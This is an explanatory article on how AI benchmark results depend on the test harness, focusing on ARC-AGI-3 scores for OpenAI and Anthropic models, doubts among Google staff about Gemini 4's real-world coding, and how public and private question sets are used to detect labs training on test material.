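| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

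Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, each step up in effort also made the run cheaper, perhaps because a model that works out how a game is played wastes fewer turns.

Oddly, the model did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. Without private reasoning, it may have done its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, besides making the task harder, the harness changes which way of thinking works best.

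OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9%, the best of the twelve results. The foundation runs each setting only once, so the lead over the other adapter runs may be partly luck. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. With the adapter, the max-effort run cost about $315 per game, while human testers earned roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

### Which score should count

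In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With the Standard harness, the model had to rely on its own notes. A score of 100% means the model completed every level and, in each game, at least matched the human baseline on average. That is demanding, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

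The choice of harness also affects which model ranks first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, which must come from the other harness, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about 2 points.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is fair because it gives every model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI argues that tests should match real use. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature switched on, so customers seldom use the models the way the Standard harness tests them.

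The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position on this point. Human players remember what they were just thinking, so a harness that deletes a model's private reasoning takes away something the human testers had. The Provider Adapter score is the better guide for someone choosing a model to use. The Standard score more narrowly measures how well a model can record what it will need later.

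Reporting both avoids having to choose, but ARC Prize's results table gives one number per model and doesn't name the harness. It shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, while on the Standard harness they rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstated the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory features in OpenAI's own test and scored only 38.3%, though on the public games, so most of the improvement to 99.9% probably came from the model.

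If the Standard score is the headline, labs gain by training models to write better notes, whereas with the Provider Adapter score they can also gain by improving the memory software around the model. ARC Prize can't fully separate model improvements from software improvements, because a lab may run its own tools behind its API, where the foundation can't see them. The foundation expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to end up behind labs' APIs, as step-by-step reasoning did when OpenAI built it into o1.

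Outside testers often depend on a lab for the right settings. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post, because it drew on sensitive information. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI labs, but it promises to publish results for a new model within 30 days of the model's release and says no sponsor can delay them.

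### Gemini 4's scores and its users

Even a fair harness may not show how useful a model is at work. On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with strong benchmark results. The same day, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found the model weaker in real use than its scores implied (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*).

*追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a longer summary of Bloomberg's article by 鲍, says the doubts about Gemini 4 mainly concerned coding. One person singled out front-end design, which determines how a website or app looks and responds. Two people familiar with the model thought it showed signs of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for test scores rather than usefulness. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, compared benchmark scores to a child's SAT result, which doesn't carry over to real-world performance.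 Surge has its own benchmarks, so it gains if labs distrust existing ones.

Google called the claims about coding inaccurate. One employee familiar with the model's development told Bloomberg that people inside Google broadly agreed Gemini 4 was at the frontier, and denied that it struggled with real coding. Ten days later, Fraga (2026) reported in *Funcionários do Google dizem que novo Gemini 4 'Carbon' rivaliza* that Google employees were comparing a newer version, Gemini 4 Carbon, with Claude Opus 5.5 in programming.

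All the critics were anonymous, and the accounts include no tasks, error rates or direct comparisons with other models. The accounts show that people inside Google disagreed, but not who was right.

A real gap wouldn't prove that Google had trained for the tests, either. Most coding benchmarks run a program's tests, which don't measure whether a page looks good, so a model could earn its scores without such training and still be poor at front-end design. METR found a similar gap between passing SWE-bench Verified's tests and satisfying a project's maintainers. The employees may also have used Gemini 4 in different software from the harness used for its published scores.

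Google seems to have judged its models by more than public rankings, rather than releasing anything with good scores. The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* reported in August, citing Bloomberg, that the company had delayed the model because its coding fell short of internal goals. Google later abandoned that version, Gemini 3.5 Pro. The internal goals may themselves have been benchmark results, however.

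### Public questions and private ones

One way to look for signs that a model was trained on a test is to compare its results on published questions with its results on questions it can't have seen. A model that has memorised the published questions should do better on them. For this reason, ARC Prize reports record scores only on unpublished puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

At the cheaper setting, the o3 preview scored 82.8% on the public puzzles and 75.7% on the semi-private ones. At the more expensive setting, it scored 91.5% and 87.5%. Those gaps of 7 and 4 points are within the 10 points that ARC Prize accepts for ARC-AGI-1, whose public puzzles it considers easier. It accepts only 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, whose two sets are closer in difficulty.

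A gap between scores on two test sets means little without knowing how much harder one set is than the other. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's documents are inconsistent on this point. The paper that introduced the benchmark describes the public games as easier, while the current testing policy describes them as harder and allows a difference of up to 15 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on the public games is consistent with the paper's description. The human testers' results could help show which description is right, because the testers hadn't seen any of the games before.

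On AA-Omniscience, results on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis published closely matched results on the private ones. This counts against the suspicion that labs earned their scores by simply memorising the published answers.

Private questions offer much less protection against a lab that trains on imitations. A lab can have a model invent and solve puzzles in a benchmark's style, then check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, close enough to the private ones that the model has little left to work out during the test. It would then do well on both public and private puzzles, so comparing the two scores would not reveal this training.

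The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not any lab intended it. It points to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given grids of numbers and correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model had learned from ARC material, but weak evidence that it was trained on imitations of the puzzles, because the puzzles have been public since 2019 and a model could pick up the colour code from ordinary web pages.

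For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones. It published 25 games and kept 110 private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. A lab that trains on copies of the public games should gain less on the official test, though it could still invent a wider range of games to train on.

If Google did train Gemini 4 on imitations of coding benchmarks, new questions in the same format might not reveal it either. A better test would be for engineers to give Gemini 4 and its rivals the same unfinished work from their own projects, then judge the results without knowing which model produced them.
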